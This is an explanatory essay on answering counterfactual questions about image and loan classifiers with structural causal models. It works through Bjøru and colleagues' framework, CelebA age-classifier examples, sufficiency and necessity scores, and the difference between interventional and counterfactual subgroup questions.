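# Explaining a classifier's predictions for a subgroup with counterfactual questions about concepts

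## What is a counterfactual question about one prediction, and how is it answered?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or loan applications, into a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and inspecting those numbers rarely shows why a particular photograph was classified as "young" rather than "old". Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that looks for reasons a person can follow. One of its methods is to ask whether the prediction would have changed if something about the input had been different. For example, would the classifier still have labelled a woman in a photograph young if her hair had been gray? Gray hair is a concept here, meaning an attribute of the input that a person can recognise and name.

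Researchers can ask a counterfactual question about one photograph or about a subgroup, such as all the men without gray hair whom a classifier labels young. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a method that answers both kinds of question with a probability, and they try it on two classifiers of celebrity photographs. The answer for a subgroup is an average of the answers for single photographs.

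### Prediction, label and concept

Write x for the input, here the pixels of a photograph, and h for the classifier, so that the prediction is ŷ = h(x). The true label y is the fact that the prediction ought to match. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the same work, distinguishes the two with the example of a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, so its predictions have nothing to do with anyone's age. Even when the prediction and label always agree, they have different places in the causal order. The pixels cause the prediction, because h computes it from them, whereas a person's age is one of the causes of the pixels.

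This matters in the celebrity example because the classifier predicts whether a person is young, and Young is also one of the concepts. Setting the concept Young to 0 means supposing that the person herself had been old. The classifier's output would not necessarily change to "old" as a result, and for one of the photographs it mostly does not.

The photographs come from CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. To explain the age classifier, h, Bjøru and colleagues kept five attributes: Gender (1 for male), Glasses, Makeup, Gray Hair and Young. They picked concepts that correlate strongly with the one the classifier predicts. The set of concepts available for explanation is z. The classifier is a standard 50-layer image network with an accuracy above 80%, so it may be wrong on a fair number of faces, but the method does not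 require h to be accurate.

A local explanation concerns one input, while a global explanation concerns the classifier's general behaviour, over all inputs or over a subgroup. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) expresses both kinds in the same form, which Bjøru and colleagues adopted: for a case with these attribute values and this decision, the decision would have been different, with a certain probability, if some attribute had had another value. In one example, an algorithm has refused a loan to an applicant called Maeve. It would have approved the loan with a probability of 28% if the purpose had been furniture. The algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, so the uncertainty comes from not knowing what else about Maeve would have changed.

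### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

In philosophy, a counterfactual is a conditional whose "if" part is false. On the account that goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) summarises it, the conditional holds when, among the worlds where the "if" part is true, the "then" part is true in all those closest to the actual world. Explainable AI borrowed the idea of a closest world. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of how the world would have to differ to produce another output, ideally with as little change as possible. In this usage, a counterfactual is in effect a second input. For a refused loan application, it is a very similar application that the classifier approves. The practice is a little older than this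 definition. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace it to 2014 work on a classifier of adult websites, where the explanation consisted of the words whose removal from the page would have changed the prediction.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds no single definition of a counterfactual explanation in explainable AI and covers several types. Some methods require only one input that gets a different prediction, while a strict closest-world reading makes a claim about all the nearest inputs.

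In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, "counterfactual" means something else. Shmueli and colleagues explain the difference by dividing a conditional into its "if" and "then" parts. A causal researcher fixes the "if" part in advance and estimates the "then" part, such as what a patient's outcome would have been without the drug. Someone producing an explanation in the style of Wachter and colleagues fixes the "then" part, such as an approved loan, and searches for an "if" part that would produce it. The search needs no causal knowledge, which Wachter and colleagues consider an advantage. But attributes depend on one another, and Galhotra and colleagues object that the smallest change to an input often corresponds to nothing that could happen to a real applicant. For example, a search might return the same woman with an aged face and hair as black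 as before, without estimating whether her hair would have stayed black.

Bjøru and colleagues ask the causal question. They choose the "if" part beforehand and compute the "then" part, except that their "then" part is a classifier's output rather than a fact about the person. They call similar-input explanations "contrastive" and keep "counterfactual" for the causal sense, which sensibly avoids confusion.

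### Causal models and the three steps

A structural causal model lets us answer causal questions by calculation. It has a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise variable. For hair colour, the noise stands for everything else that affects whether someone goes gray, such as genes or a preference for dyeing their hair. It does not mean measurement error here. The model is fully specified once it also has a probability distribution over the noise, which is unobserved.

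An intervention, written do(Young = 0), replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from selecting old people from a dataset. If the old people in a dataset are mostly men, learning that someone in it is old makes it more likely that the person is a man, but making someone old would not change their gender. An interventional query is a question about what would happen under an intervention, and it does not use facts that the intervention could have changed. An example is "What share of women would have gray hair if all women were old?"

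A counterfactual query, unlike an interventional one, takes account of the observed facts about an individual. Suppose we ask what hair colour a young woman whose hair is not gray would have if she were old. We can't simply copy over her present hair colour, since age might have changed it, but it does rule out that she is one of the few people who are gray at any age. The standard procedure, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. The first, abduction, is to find which values of the noise are compatible with the observed facts; the second, action, is to perform the intervention; and the third, prediction, is to run the altered model with the noise found in the first step. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that these steps define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, so the answer depends strongly on how the modeller has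 built in the noise. Without the abduction step, the same procedure answers an interventional query, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out.

Sometimes abduction recovers the noise exactly. In the example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), each variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term, so the noise can be found by subtraction. Suppose savings equal a tenth of income plus noise, and someone who earns 30,000 has saved 5,000. The noise must be 2,000, so on an income of 50,000 the same person would have saved 7,000. Given the model, this answer is certain. Subtraction doesn't work for yes-or-no concepts. Many people are young and not gray, for different underlying reasons, and abduction can only change how probable each reason is. In the Bayesian terms of *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, the observation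 turns a prior distribution over the noise into a posterior one. The final answer is a probability because some uncertainty about the noise remains.

The supposition "had she been different" can be read in two ways. Pearl's procedure keeps the person's background noise and breaks the causal law that determined the changed variable. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the alternative, which keeps the laws intact and changes the background conditions to make the supposition true. If a young woman had had gray hair, she would still be young on Pearl's reading, but on a backtracking reading she might have gray hair because she was older. Bjøru and colleagues use Pearl's reading throughout. It has a clear advantage for explaining a classifier, because a change in the prediction can then be attributed to the hair rather than to age.

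### The classifier, the generator and the causal model

Galhotra and colleagues study inputs that are tables, with columns such as income, savings and credit history. These columns are already concepts, so a causal model over them is enough to answer a counterfactual question. A photograph has no column for gray hair, and changes to single pixels aren't meaningful to people, so Bjøru and colleagues combine three components.

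Answering the question requires the classifier h, a causal model M over the concepts z with noise u, and a generator α. The generator produces an input x = α(z, w) from the concepts and the remaining information w, which covers whatever the concepts leave out, such as the background of the picture, the pose and the shape of the face. This remaining information need not be interpretable. Causation runs from the noise to the concepts, from the concepts and w to the pixels, and from the pixels to the prediction. The generator also has to work in reverse, recovering z and w from a photograph. In CelebA, the attribute labels already provide z.

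This calculation assumes that z and w are independent. It holds w fixed when it changes a concept, which is correct only if a real change in the concept would leave w unchanged. If wrinkles were part of w, for example, setting Young to 0 would produce a supposedly old woman with smooth skin, and the classifier's prediction for her would be little evidence of how it treats old women. The assumption is hard to satisfy in the celebrity example. Bjøru and colleagues assign the 35 CelebA attributes they did not select to w, and CelebA's attributes include bags under the eyes, which they expect to appear when a person is made old. In their implementation, w is the entire original photograph, which cannot be independent of the concepts visible in it, and they rely on the image generator to overwrite the previous concept values.

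The method also assumes that each concept in the causal model has its own noise variable and that these variables are independent of one another, which excludes hidden common causes among the concepts. The model must also be fully specified for the answer to be a single number. Bjøru and colleagues concede that data, even from experiments, cannot determine the model's functions exactly, so someone who knows the subject has to specify them, and no automatic test can confirm that the choice was right.

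### The calculation for one input

For a given change, the concepts fall into three groups. Let a be the concept to be changed and a′ its new value. Let d be the downstream concepts, those that the graph makes effects of a, and let r be the rest, which the change leaves as they are. With Young as the changed concept, d consists of Gray Hair and Glasses, and r of Gender and Makeup. The equation that Bjøru and colleagues derive, in slightly simpler notation, is

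P(prediction would be ŷ′ | x, ŷ) = Σ over d′ of P(downstream concepts would be d′ | a, d, r) × I[h(α(a′, d′, r, w)) = ŷ′]

where I[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every combination of values d′ that the downstream concepts could take.

The calculation begins with abduction. The values a, d and r are known from the photograph, and abduction keeps only the noise values u for which the model's functions reproduce the observed d. The probability of each remaining u is then divided by their total probability so that the weights add up to one. Only the noise of the downstream concepts matters, because the concepts in r keep their observed values and the intervention disconnects a from its own noise.

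Next one sets a to a′ and runs the functions again with the surviving noise. Every surviving u now produces some combination d′, and adding up the weights of those that produce the same combination gives its probability. In symbols, with f for the functions of the downstream concepts taken together:

P(d′ | a, d, r) = Σ P(u) × I[f(a, r, u) = d] × I[f(a′, r, u) = d′] ÷ Σ P(u) × I[f(a, r, u) = d]

with both sums over u. The two indicators in the numerator contain the same u. That shared u is what makes the result a statement about this person, with her own background, rather than about old people in general.

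For each combination d′, the generator produces an image with the new value a′, the downstream values d′ and everything else as in the original. The classifier h then classifies each image. The final probability is the total weight of the combinations whose images get the prediction ŷ′. The number of images doubles with each yes-or-no downstream concept, so two concepts require four images and ten require 1,024.

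The original prediction ŷ appears only on the left-hand side of the equation. Because h always returns the same output for x, ŷ adds no information once x is known.

### Gray hair, worked through

Gray Hair has two direct causes in the model, Gender and Young. A rule that assigns gray or not gray to each of the four combinations of these causes is a possible function for hair colour, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. The noise variable picks one of them for each person. Bjøru and colleagues gave eleven of the rules a probability of zero, among them all those by which somebody would be gray when young and not when old. Five rules remain:

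| Rule for gray hair | Probability | Young woman | Old woman | Young man | Old man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.774 | no | no | no | no |
| Men only, once old | 0.151 | no | no | no | yes |
| Everyone, once old | 0.071 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Women once old, men always | 0.003 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Always | 0.001 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The probabilities come from the dataset. In each column, the probabilities of the rules with a "yes" add up to the share of gray-haired people in that group, which is 0.001 for young women, 0.075 for old women, 0.004 for young men and 0.226 for old men. Those four shares, with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, determine all five probabilities.

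A young woman without gray hair rules out only "always", so the remaining rules have a total probability of 0.999. Two of them, "everyone, once old" and "women once old, men always", would have given her gray hair if she had been old. The probability that she would have had gray hair is therefore (0.071 + 0.003) / 0.999, or about 0.074.

For a young man without gray hair, the observation excludes more rules, since both "always" and "women once old, men always" would have made him gray already. The probabilities of the remaining rules add up to 0.996. He would go gray with age under "men only, once old" and "everyone, once old", so his probability of doing so is (0.151 + 0.071) / 0.996 = 0.222 / 0.996, or about 0.223, three times the woman's.

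Without the abduction step, the figures would have been 0.075 and 0.226, the shares of gray-haired people among old women and old men. Abduction hardly matters here because almost nobody in the data is gray when young, so a young person's lack of gray hair is little evidence of whether they would be gray when old. The numbers also reflect the celebrity photographs in CelebA rather than people in general. In this table, more than three quarters of people would never go gray at any age. Bjøru and colleagues suggest rebalancing the distribution to get explanations closer to ordinary expectations.

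### How one photograph gets the answer 0.121

One of the photographs shows a young woman with makeup, without glasses and without gray hair, whom the classifier labels young. If she had been old, would the classifier have labelled her old? Young affects both Gray Hair and Glasses, so the generator has to produce four old versions of her, one for each combination of the two. The classifier labels three of them old, but wrongly labels the version with neither gray hair nor glasses young.

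The answer is therefore the probability that she would have had gray hair, glasses or both. Bjøru and colleagues report it as 0.121. They print the noise table for gray hair only, but one can work backward to the probability for glasses. The noise variables are independent, and if neither concept causes the other, the chance of neither is the product of the separate chances. With g for the probability that she would have worn glasses,

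1 − (1 − 0.074) × (1 − g) = 0.121

which gives g ≈ 0.051. The four images then have these weights:

| Old version of the woman | Weight | Classifier's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gray hair nor glasses | 0.879 | young |
| Gray hair only | 0.070 | old |
| Glasses only | 0.047 | old |
| Both | 0.004 | old |

The last three weights add up to 0.121, which is the answer for this photograph. The aged face alone does not change the prediction; gray hair or glasses must appear as well. The number does not measure the classifier's confidence, since the classifier gives a definite output for each of the four images. It also does not mean that age has little to do with how the classifier sorts faces in general, since the answer to the same question is 1 for two other photographs in the same study, one of a man and one of a woman.

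If the concepts were treated as independent, changing Young would leave hair and glasses as they were. Only the first image in the table would be needed, and the answer would be 0. Skipping abduction instead makes the answer too high. Bjøru and colleagues did this with a causal Bayesian network, which has a causal graph and probabilities but no functions or noise, and got 0.137. Such a network draws hair colour and glasses afresh for an old woman, without taking into account that this woman has neither gray hair nor glasses. Most of the gap between 0.121 and 0.137 must come from the glasses, because the two figures for gray hair are 0.074 and 0.075. More young women wear glasses than have gray hair, so the absence of glasses is more informative. The value 0.121 also depends on the functions that Bjøru and colleagues chose, and other models that fit the same data give values as high as 0.138.

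### Concepts with nothing downstream

In the age example, Gray Hair does not affect any other concept, so giving a person gray hair leaves age, gender, makeup and glasses unchanged in the model. The sum in the equation therefore has only one term, with a weight of 1, and the generator produces one image. The answer is 1 if the classifier's prediction changes and 0 if it does not. The calculation needs only h and α, not the noise table, but one still needs the graph to know that Gray Hair does not affect the other concepts.

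The man and the woman who both got the answer 1 for age get different answers for gray hair. When only the hair is changed to gray, the classifier's prediction changes to "old" for the man but stays "young" for the woman, so the answers are 1 for him and 0 for her. Adding glasses changes neither prediction. The classifier is wrong about the gray-haired man, who is still young, though Bjøru and colleagues warn that the poorer quality of the gray-haired images may have contributed to the mistake.

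The same observation limits a claim they make for their method. They argue for counting downstream changes because, they say, a concept's total influence stays the same however finely the vocabulary is divided, whereas its direct influence shrinks as more of the intermediate concepts are named. This cannot be quite right for a single photograph; at best, the total stays constant on average over many. If the vocabulary contained only Young, no concept would lie downstream of it. The generator would produce one old version of the woman with makeup, perhaps gray and perhaps not, and the answer would have to be 0 or 1. It can be 0.121 only because Gray Hair and Glasses are in the vocabulary.

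## What does the question measure when it is asked of a subgroup?

The answer can differ from one photograph to the next. For the question about age, it was 0.121 for one young woman and 1 for another. Bjøru and colleagues therefore also ask their questions of subgroups. They find that people without gray hair whom the classifier labels young would have been labelled old with a probability of 0.318 if their hair had been gray.

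The general form of the question is

P(prediction would be ŷ′ under do(a = a′) | z_s, ŷ)

where a is the concept that changes, a′ is its new value and ŷ′ is the new prediction. The subgroup consists of all inputs that share the concept values z_s and the prediction ŷ. The old value of a has to be among the values in z_s. It must differ from a′, and ŷ must differ from ŷ′. Adding Gender = 1 to z_s would narrow the subgroup to men.

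### The two conditions

The photographs in a subgroup need to share both the concept's original value and the classifier's prediction, as an imaginary set of 1,000 photographs shows. In this set, changing a person's hair to gray sometimes changes the prediction from "young" to "old" but never from "old" to "young".

| Hair | Prediction | Photographs | Prediction would switch if the hair changed |
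|---|---|---|---|
| Not gray | young | 400 | 120 |
| Not gray | old | 200 | 0 |
| Gray | old | 300 | 225 |
| Gray | young | 100 | 0 |

The 400 photographs in the top row form the subgroup for the gray-hair question, and the answer is 120/400 = 0.30.

If we drop the condition on hair and include everyone the classifier labels young, the group gains 100 people who already have gray hair. Setting their hair to gray changes nothing, so they keep the label "young" and the answer falls to 120/500 = 0.24. The classifier treats hair as before, and the answer is lower only because the group now includes these people.

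Dropping the condition on the prediction raises the figure instead. Of the 600 people without gray hair, 200 are already labeled "old" and would stay so after the change, and another 120 would switch to "old". The figure is then 320/600, or 0.53, but most of those 320 people would have the label without the change. For a classifier that labels everyone "old", the figure would be 1 even though hair has no influence. If the condition is kept, the subgroup for such a classifier is empty, and the question rightly has no answer because there is no "young" prediction to change.

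### Sufficiency and necessity

The subgroup probability is a probability of sufficiency, which is one of three related quantities that Judea Pearl defined for a yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no effect. With gray hair as the cause and the label "old" as the effect, they are:

- Probability of sufficiency: P(old if gray | not gray, young)
- Probability of necessity: P(young if not gray | gray, old)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: P(old if gray, and young if not gray)

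In the imaginary set, the probability of sufficiency is 0.30 and the probability of necessity is 225/300 = 0.75. The joint probability has no condition, so it covers all 1,000 photographs. It counts those that the classifier would label old with gray hair and young without it. Some of these people actually have gray hair, and they are the 225 from the necessity calculation. The others are the 120 from the sufficiency calculation. The joint probability is therefore 345/1,000 = 0.345, or in general

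P(gray, old) × necessity + P(not gray, young) × sufficiency = 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.345

Sufficiency and necessity concern different people, so one can be high while the other is low. If a classifier labels people old whenever they have gray hair or wrinkles, gray hair is always sufficient for people who have neither. But it is rarely necessary if most gray-haired people also have wrinkles.

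### Scores for loan decisions

Galhotra and colleagues used the three probabilities as scores in a system called LEWIS. It explains decisions that have a good and a bad outcome, such as whether to approve a loan, and it ranks the values of each attribute from worse to better. The sufficiency score is the probability that a refused applicant would have been approved with a better value of the attribute, and the necessity score is the probability that an approved applicant would have been refused with a worse one. They use the third score, the joint probability, as a general measure of how well an attribute explains the algorithm's decisions.

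Each score also has a context, which is a set of values for other attributes. If the context is empty, the score is global, and if it contains all the other attributes, the score describes an individual. A context that contains only some of them gives a contextual score for a subgroup.

The 28% for Maeve, whose loan the algorithm refused, is an individual sufficiency score. Another applicant, Irrfan, got his loan, so the relevant score for him is necessity. His necessity score for credit history is 53%, the probability that he would have been refused if his credit history had been worse. At the subgroup level, a better checking-account status is more likely to reverse a refusal for men than for women.

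This example is based on 1,000 real records of German bank customers. Over the whole population, account status and credit history have sufficiency scores close to 1 but low necessity scores. Galhotra and colleagues explain that a good applicant usually has several attributes in their favor, so a worse value for one of them seldom reverses an approval. In a second dataset, on American incomes, age is instead often necessary for a prediction of high income but seldom sufficient. They attribute this to marriage, because the dataset records household income for married people, and a person can grow older without marrying.

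The contextual scores can reveal unequal treatment. Galhotra and colleagues examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The sufficiency scores for earlier crimes and juvenile crimes were higher for Black offenders than for white offenders, so a longer record would worsen the prediction more often for Black offenders.

LEWIS scores an attribute by taking the maximum over all pairs of its values, so an attribute with ten values has many more chances to score highly than an attribute with two. This makes attributes harder to compare. For example, dividing income into finer bands could raise its rank without any change in the algorithm.

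### From loan decisions to photographs

LEWIS can score an attribute that isn't an input to the algorithm, as long as the attribute affects one of the inputs. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set its prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The algorithm did not use income, but people with low incomes tended to live farther from those stores and so paid more. With photographs, every concept affects the prediction indirectly, because the classifier receives only pixels.

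Bjøru and colleagues also stopped assuming that one outcome is preferred. LEWIS needs a preferred decision because it explains refusals by sufficiency and approvals by necessity. It also needs an order among an attribute's values, which it infers from the algorithm's output if there is no natural one. For a face, neither "young" nor "old" is the better label, and gray hair is not a higher value than black. Bjøru and colleagues therefore define sufficiency for any change of value and any change of prediction.

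This makes a separate formula for necessity largely redundant. LEWIS's necessity score is the probability that approved applicants with one value would have been refused with another. It already applies to a subgroup with a fixed old value and a fixed prediction, and it has the same form as a sufficiency score once no decision is treated as the good one.

For a yes-or-no concept and two classes, both questions have the same answer. Among people without gray hair whom the classifier labels young, the probability that gray hair would have been sufficient for the label "old" is also the probability that their lack of gray hair was necessary for the label "young". Bjøru and colleagues mention probabilities of necessity as future work, but in this sense they have already calculated some. The probability that gray hair was necessary for the label "old" concerns a different subgroup, the gray-haired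 people whom the classifier labels old. In the imaginary set it is 0.75, compared with 0.30 for the first subgroup.

### Reading the number as an attribution

An attribution is a score for how much something contributes to a prediction. Bjøru and colleagues interpret the subgroup probability as an attribution of the new prediction to the new value. The probability is only indirect evidence of how much the old value contributed to the old prediction.

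The difference matters once a concept has more than two values. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* describes a classifier that recommends where to take a friend, based on the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity. When it is freezing, the classifier recommends the cinema both for friends who like reading and for friends who like climbing. If it were hot, it would recommend the beach for both. If it were mild, it would recommend the mountains for the climbers but still the cinema for the readers.

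Suppose there are as many readers as climbers and the temperature does not affect what they like. For this subgroup, the probability of a recommendation other than the cinema is 1 if the new value is "hot" and 0.5 if it is "mild". Freezing weather was not necessary for the reader's cinema recommendation, since mild weather would have led to the same one, but the figure for "hot" alone might suggest that it was. An attribution for temperature therefore has to specify the new value, and a claim that the old value was necessary has to cover all the alternatives.

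Because Gray Hair has no downstream concepts, each photograph's answer is 0 or 1, and the average, 0.318, is the share of photographs whose prediction would switch. It does not mean that every person in the subgroup has a 32% chance of being classified as old. For Young, the average also includes intermediate answers such as 0.121.

The probabilities for different concepts also need not add up to 1, because two changes can each be sufficient on their own. For the young man whose prediction changes both when he is made old and when only his hair is made gray, both probabilities are 1. Some attribution methods instead divide a prediction among the features. A high probability of sufficiency also does not show that a concept accounts for many of the classifier's actual predictions, because it describes only people who lack the new value, and very few people might have that value.

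In words, the result is that for people without gray hair whom the classifier labelled young, the label would have been "old" with a probability of 0.318 if their hair had been gray. Bjøru and colleagues describe this form of explanation for single inputs. They prefer explanations that change few concepts and have a high probability, and they suggest that one could set a minimum probability and then omit the number to make the explanation easier to understand. Omitting it is harmless for a photograph whose probability is 1, but riskier for a subgroup, because with a minimum of 0.9 the explanation would seem to apply to everyone when it could be wrong for one person in ten.

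### Other questions about groups

Several methods with similar names are used for different questions. *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) looks for shared advice, such as a bank might give to a whole group of refused applicants. A basic group-wise counterfactual explanation adds the same shift d to every input x in a group, giving x′ = x + d. The shift then has to be large enough for the member that is hardest to move. *Unifying Perspectives* therefore keeps only the direction d the same for the whole group and gives each member its own distance k, so that x′ = x + k·d.

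Furman and colleagues' method finds both the groups and the changes. It starts with as many possible shifts as there are inputs and penalises the number of groups, which leads inputs to share shifts. Bjøru and colleagues choose the subgroup and the change in advance, so only the share of predictions that switch is unknown. They can report a share of 0.318 as a finding, but Furman and colleagues would count it as a failed explanation because they want the prediction to change for every member of a group. Furman and colleagues also penalise new inputs that would be unusual for the desired class, which makes the inputs realistic but doesn't make them causal predictions.

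*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* defines a global sufficient reason against a class as a set of feature values that no input of that class contains. In the example of the friend, "hot" is such a reason against the cinema, because the classifier never recommends the cinema on a hot day, whatever the friend likes. Making the day hot is therefore guaranteed to move an input out of the cinema class, so the probability of leaving is 1 in every subgroup. For climbers on a freezing day, changing the weather to "mild" also gives a probability of 1, but "mild" is not a global sufficient reason, because the classifier recommends the cinema to readers on mild days. A single exception among all possible inputs rules out a global sufficient reason, but it lowers the probability for a subgroup only in proportion to its weight there.

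A classifier can also be at fault for treating a concept as sufficient for a label. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) examines whether classifiers of abusive language treat negative words about a protected group as sufficient for abuse, regardless of context. It uses 140 hateful sentences, such as those calling a group disgusting, and 140 harmless ones, such as those telling somebody to stop calling the group disgusting. A classifier that considers context should separate the two kinds.

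Their measure of false sufficiency is 1 minus the classifier's accuracy on these sentences, averaged over all thresholds for calling a sentence abusive. Two of the classifiers scored 0.40 and 0.41, and the third scored 0.50, the score of a classifier that cannot tell the two kinds apart. A classifier that labelled all 280 sentences harmless would also score 0.50, so this score alone does not prove false sufficiency. But over a wide range of thresholds, all three classifiers labelled most sentences of both kinds abusive.

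This test compares the predictions with the true labels on sentences that already contain the concept, without changing the sentences. A subgroup question starts with inputs that lack the new value and does not need the true label. Nejadgholi and colleagues also used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which does not require such a test set. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to a concept and measures whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the score for abuse. Such a step may raise the score for every sentence without changing any prediction, in which case the probability of sufficiency would be 0.

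### Does it matter which causal path was active?

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues objected in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (September 2026) that Pearl's probabilities can identify the wrong attribute as the cause, because they don't account for which causal path was active in the case at hand. In their example, the Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without looking at it, so the reason must be her gender. Yet if she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had had good credit, the bank would still have rejected her because she is a woman. Neither change alone would have got her the loan, so both probabilities are 0.

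In a second version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men. It rejects anyone it does not check. It approves 90% of the women who pass, all of the men who pass and 5% of the men who fail. For rejected women with bad credit, like Alice, the two probabilities of approval are now:

- if their credit had been good: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- if they had been men: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

Urbaniak and colleagues treat the rejection as the effect, so they call these "probabilities of necessity". The same numbers are the probabilities that good credit, or being a man, would have been sufficient for approval. By this measure, credit is four times as important as gender, although the bank never looked at Alice's credit.

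Urbaniak and colleagues propose an alternative, probabilistic causal impact, which borrows an idea from the philosophical literature on actual causes. We change a suspected cause while holding some other variables, called witnesses, at their actual values. Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and make her a man, the bank checks her credit with a probability of 0.9 and then approves the loan, so the probability for gender rises from 0.045 to 0.9. The probability for credit stays at 0.18.

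The right witnesses are seldom obvious, so the method draws them at random, along with the causes to change and their new values. It simulates the outcome with the new values and with the actual ones, scores the result, and averages over many draws. The user must supply a fitted causal model, the distributions for the draws and the scoring function. If a cause shows up only with a rare combination of witnesses, the sampling may miss it.

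The simpler measure is a reasonable choice for finding out what would change a decision. Of the rejected women with bad credit, 18% would have got a loan if their credit had been good, and 4.5% would have got one if they had been men with bad credit. Both figures are correct and would be useful to someone advising these women, but they are misleading as an account of what counted against them with the bank.

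The trouble in the second version also comes partly from leaving out the known fact that the bank did not check Alice. The figure of 0.18 allows for the possibility that it did. Whether the bank checks a woman does not depend on her credit, so if we add this fact to the context, abduction leaves her unchecked and the probability for credit drops to 0. The probability for gender lies between 0.044 and 0.05, depending on how the model relates the checks of men to those of women. Gender then ranks above credit without any witnesses. Adding the fact does not help with the bank's original policy, where both probabilities remain 0 and only a witness singles out gender.

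Using witnesses also requires choosing how to weight them, which the simpler measure avoids. For the young woman whose answer for age was 0.121, the probability is 0.051 if her hair is held at its actual value, 0.074 if her glasses are, 0 if both are and 0.121 if neither is. The average is about 0.062 with equal weights, but other weights could give anything from 0 to 0.121. Bjøru and colleagues always let the downstream concepts change, so they have no weights to choose, although their answer depends on which concepts the vocabulary contains.

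Witnesses are also unlikely to solve the problem for an image classifier. One can hold the bank's credit check fixed because it is a variable in the causal model. A neural network might likewise use hair colour for some faces and ignore it for others, but none of the five concepts in the age example represents whether it did. To use that fact as a witness, one would have to add the network's internal states to the causal model.

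## When is the subgroup question interventional, and when is it counterfactual?

A question about a subgroup is counterfactual if the imagined change could alter any of the facts that define the subgroup (the question's context). Otherwise it is interventional. Bjøru and colleagues give this rule for subgroups that share concept values. It extends to subgroups that share a prediction, because in their framework every concept can affect the prediction through the pixels.

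One can often answer an interventional question with a causal graph and enough data, or in principle with an experiment. A counterfactual question generally also requires a fully specified model, though some questions that count as counterfactual under the rule can be answered from ordinary data.

### Five contexts for one change

Suppose a classifier labels people "old" exactly when they have gray hair. Half of the population is young, and 10% of young people and 30% of old people have gray hair. Age and hair colour have no common cause, and gender affects neither. We apply do(Young = 0), which makes people old, and want the probability that the classifier would then label them "old".

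| Context | Could making people old alter it? | Kind of question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Interventional | 0.30 |
| Gender = male | No | Interventional | 0.30 |
| Young = 1 | Yes | Counterfactual | 0.30 |
| Gray Hair = 0 | Yes | Counterfactual | 0.125 |
| Young = 1, prediction "young" | Yes | Counterfactual | 0.222 |

The last two answers also assume that ageing never removes gray hair.

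Without a context, the question is what would happen if everyone were old. Nothing else connects age with hair colour here, so people made old would have gray hair as often as people who are already old, and the answer is 0.30.

Asking what a classifier would predict for men if they were made old is an interventional question, because making them old does not change who is in the group. Galhotra and colleagues' claim that the do-operator can express questions only about a whole population is therefore too strong. Their own proofs replace a counterfactual about a subgroup with an interventional query when the changed attribute has no effect on the attributes that define the subgroup.

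Whether a question about a subgroup is interventional or counterfactual depends on the graph. In the graph that Bjøru and colleagues use for the age classifier, age does not affect makeup, so a question about women with makeup is interventional. Someone who believes that women change their makeup as they get older would add an arrow from Young to Makeup, which would make the same question counterfactual.

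When the context includes Young = 1, the question combines two situations, the actual one in which these people are young and a hypothetical one in which they are old. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, explain that an expression with do() describes a single hypothetical world. After do(Young = 0), nobody in that world is young, so there are no young people to select. The answer in the example is still 0.30, because we learn nothing about how someone's hair would respond to age from knowing that they are young.

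The context Gray Hair = 0 is easier to misread because it can be combined with the change in two ways. The first is to make everyone old and then select the people without gray hair. The classifier never labels such people old, so the answer would be 0. The second is to select the people who have no gray hair now and then imagine them old. They make up 80% of the population (45 percentage points young and 35 old). The old ones would stay as they are. If ageing never removes gray hair, a fifth of all young people would acquire it. That is 10% of the population, so the answer is 10/80 = 0.125.

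Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, distinguishes the interventional and counterfactual readings with an example in which education affects skill and only skill affects salary. In the interventional reading, we assign people an education and then look only at those who reach a certain skill level, and education makes no difference to their salary. In the counterfactual reading, we take the people who have that skill level today and ask what they would earn with more schooling. Some of them would earn more, because they had no schooling and would have become more skilled with it. Pearl says he has never seen the interventional reading posed as a research question for its own sake. It would also be a poor explanation of a classifier, since it compares different people before and after the change.

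### Counterfactual questions that ordinary data can answer

The question about everyone who is young has a well-known counterpart in medicine and economics, the effect of treatment on the treated. For example, a policy maker considering ending a job-training programme wants to know what its graduates would have earned without it. People who enrol have particular needs and abilities, so the earnings of the general population are a poor guide. In the age example, being young corresponds to having been treated, and the label to earnings.

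One can often calculate the answer with an adjustment formula. Let a be the value that the people in the subgroup hold and a′ the new value, and let c be the values of some other variables. Then

P(prediction would be ŷ′ under do(a = a′) | a) = Σ over c of P(ŷ′ | a′, c) × P(c | a)

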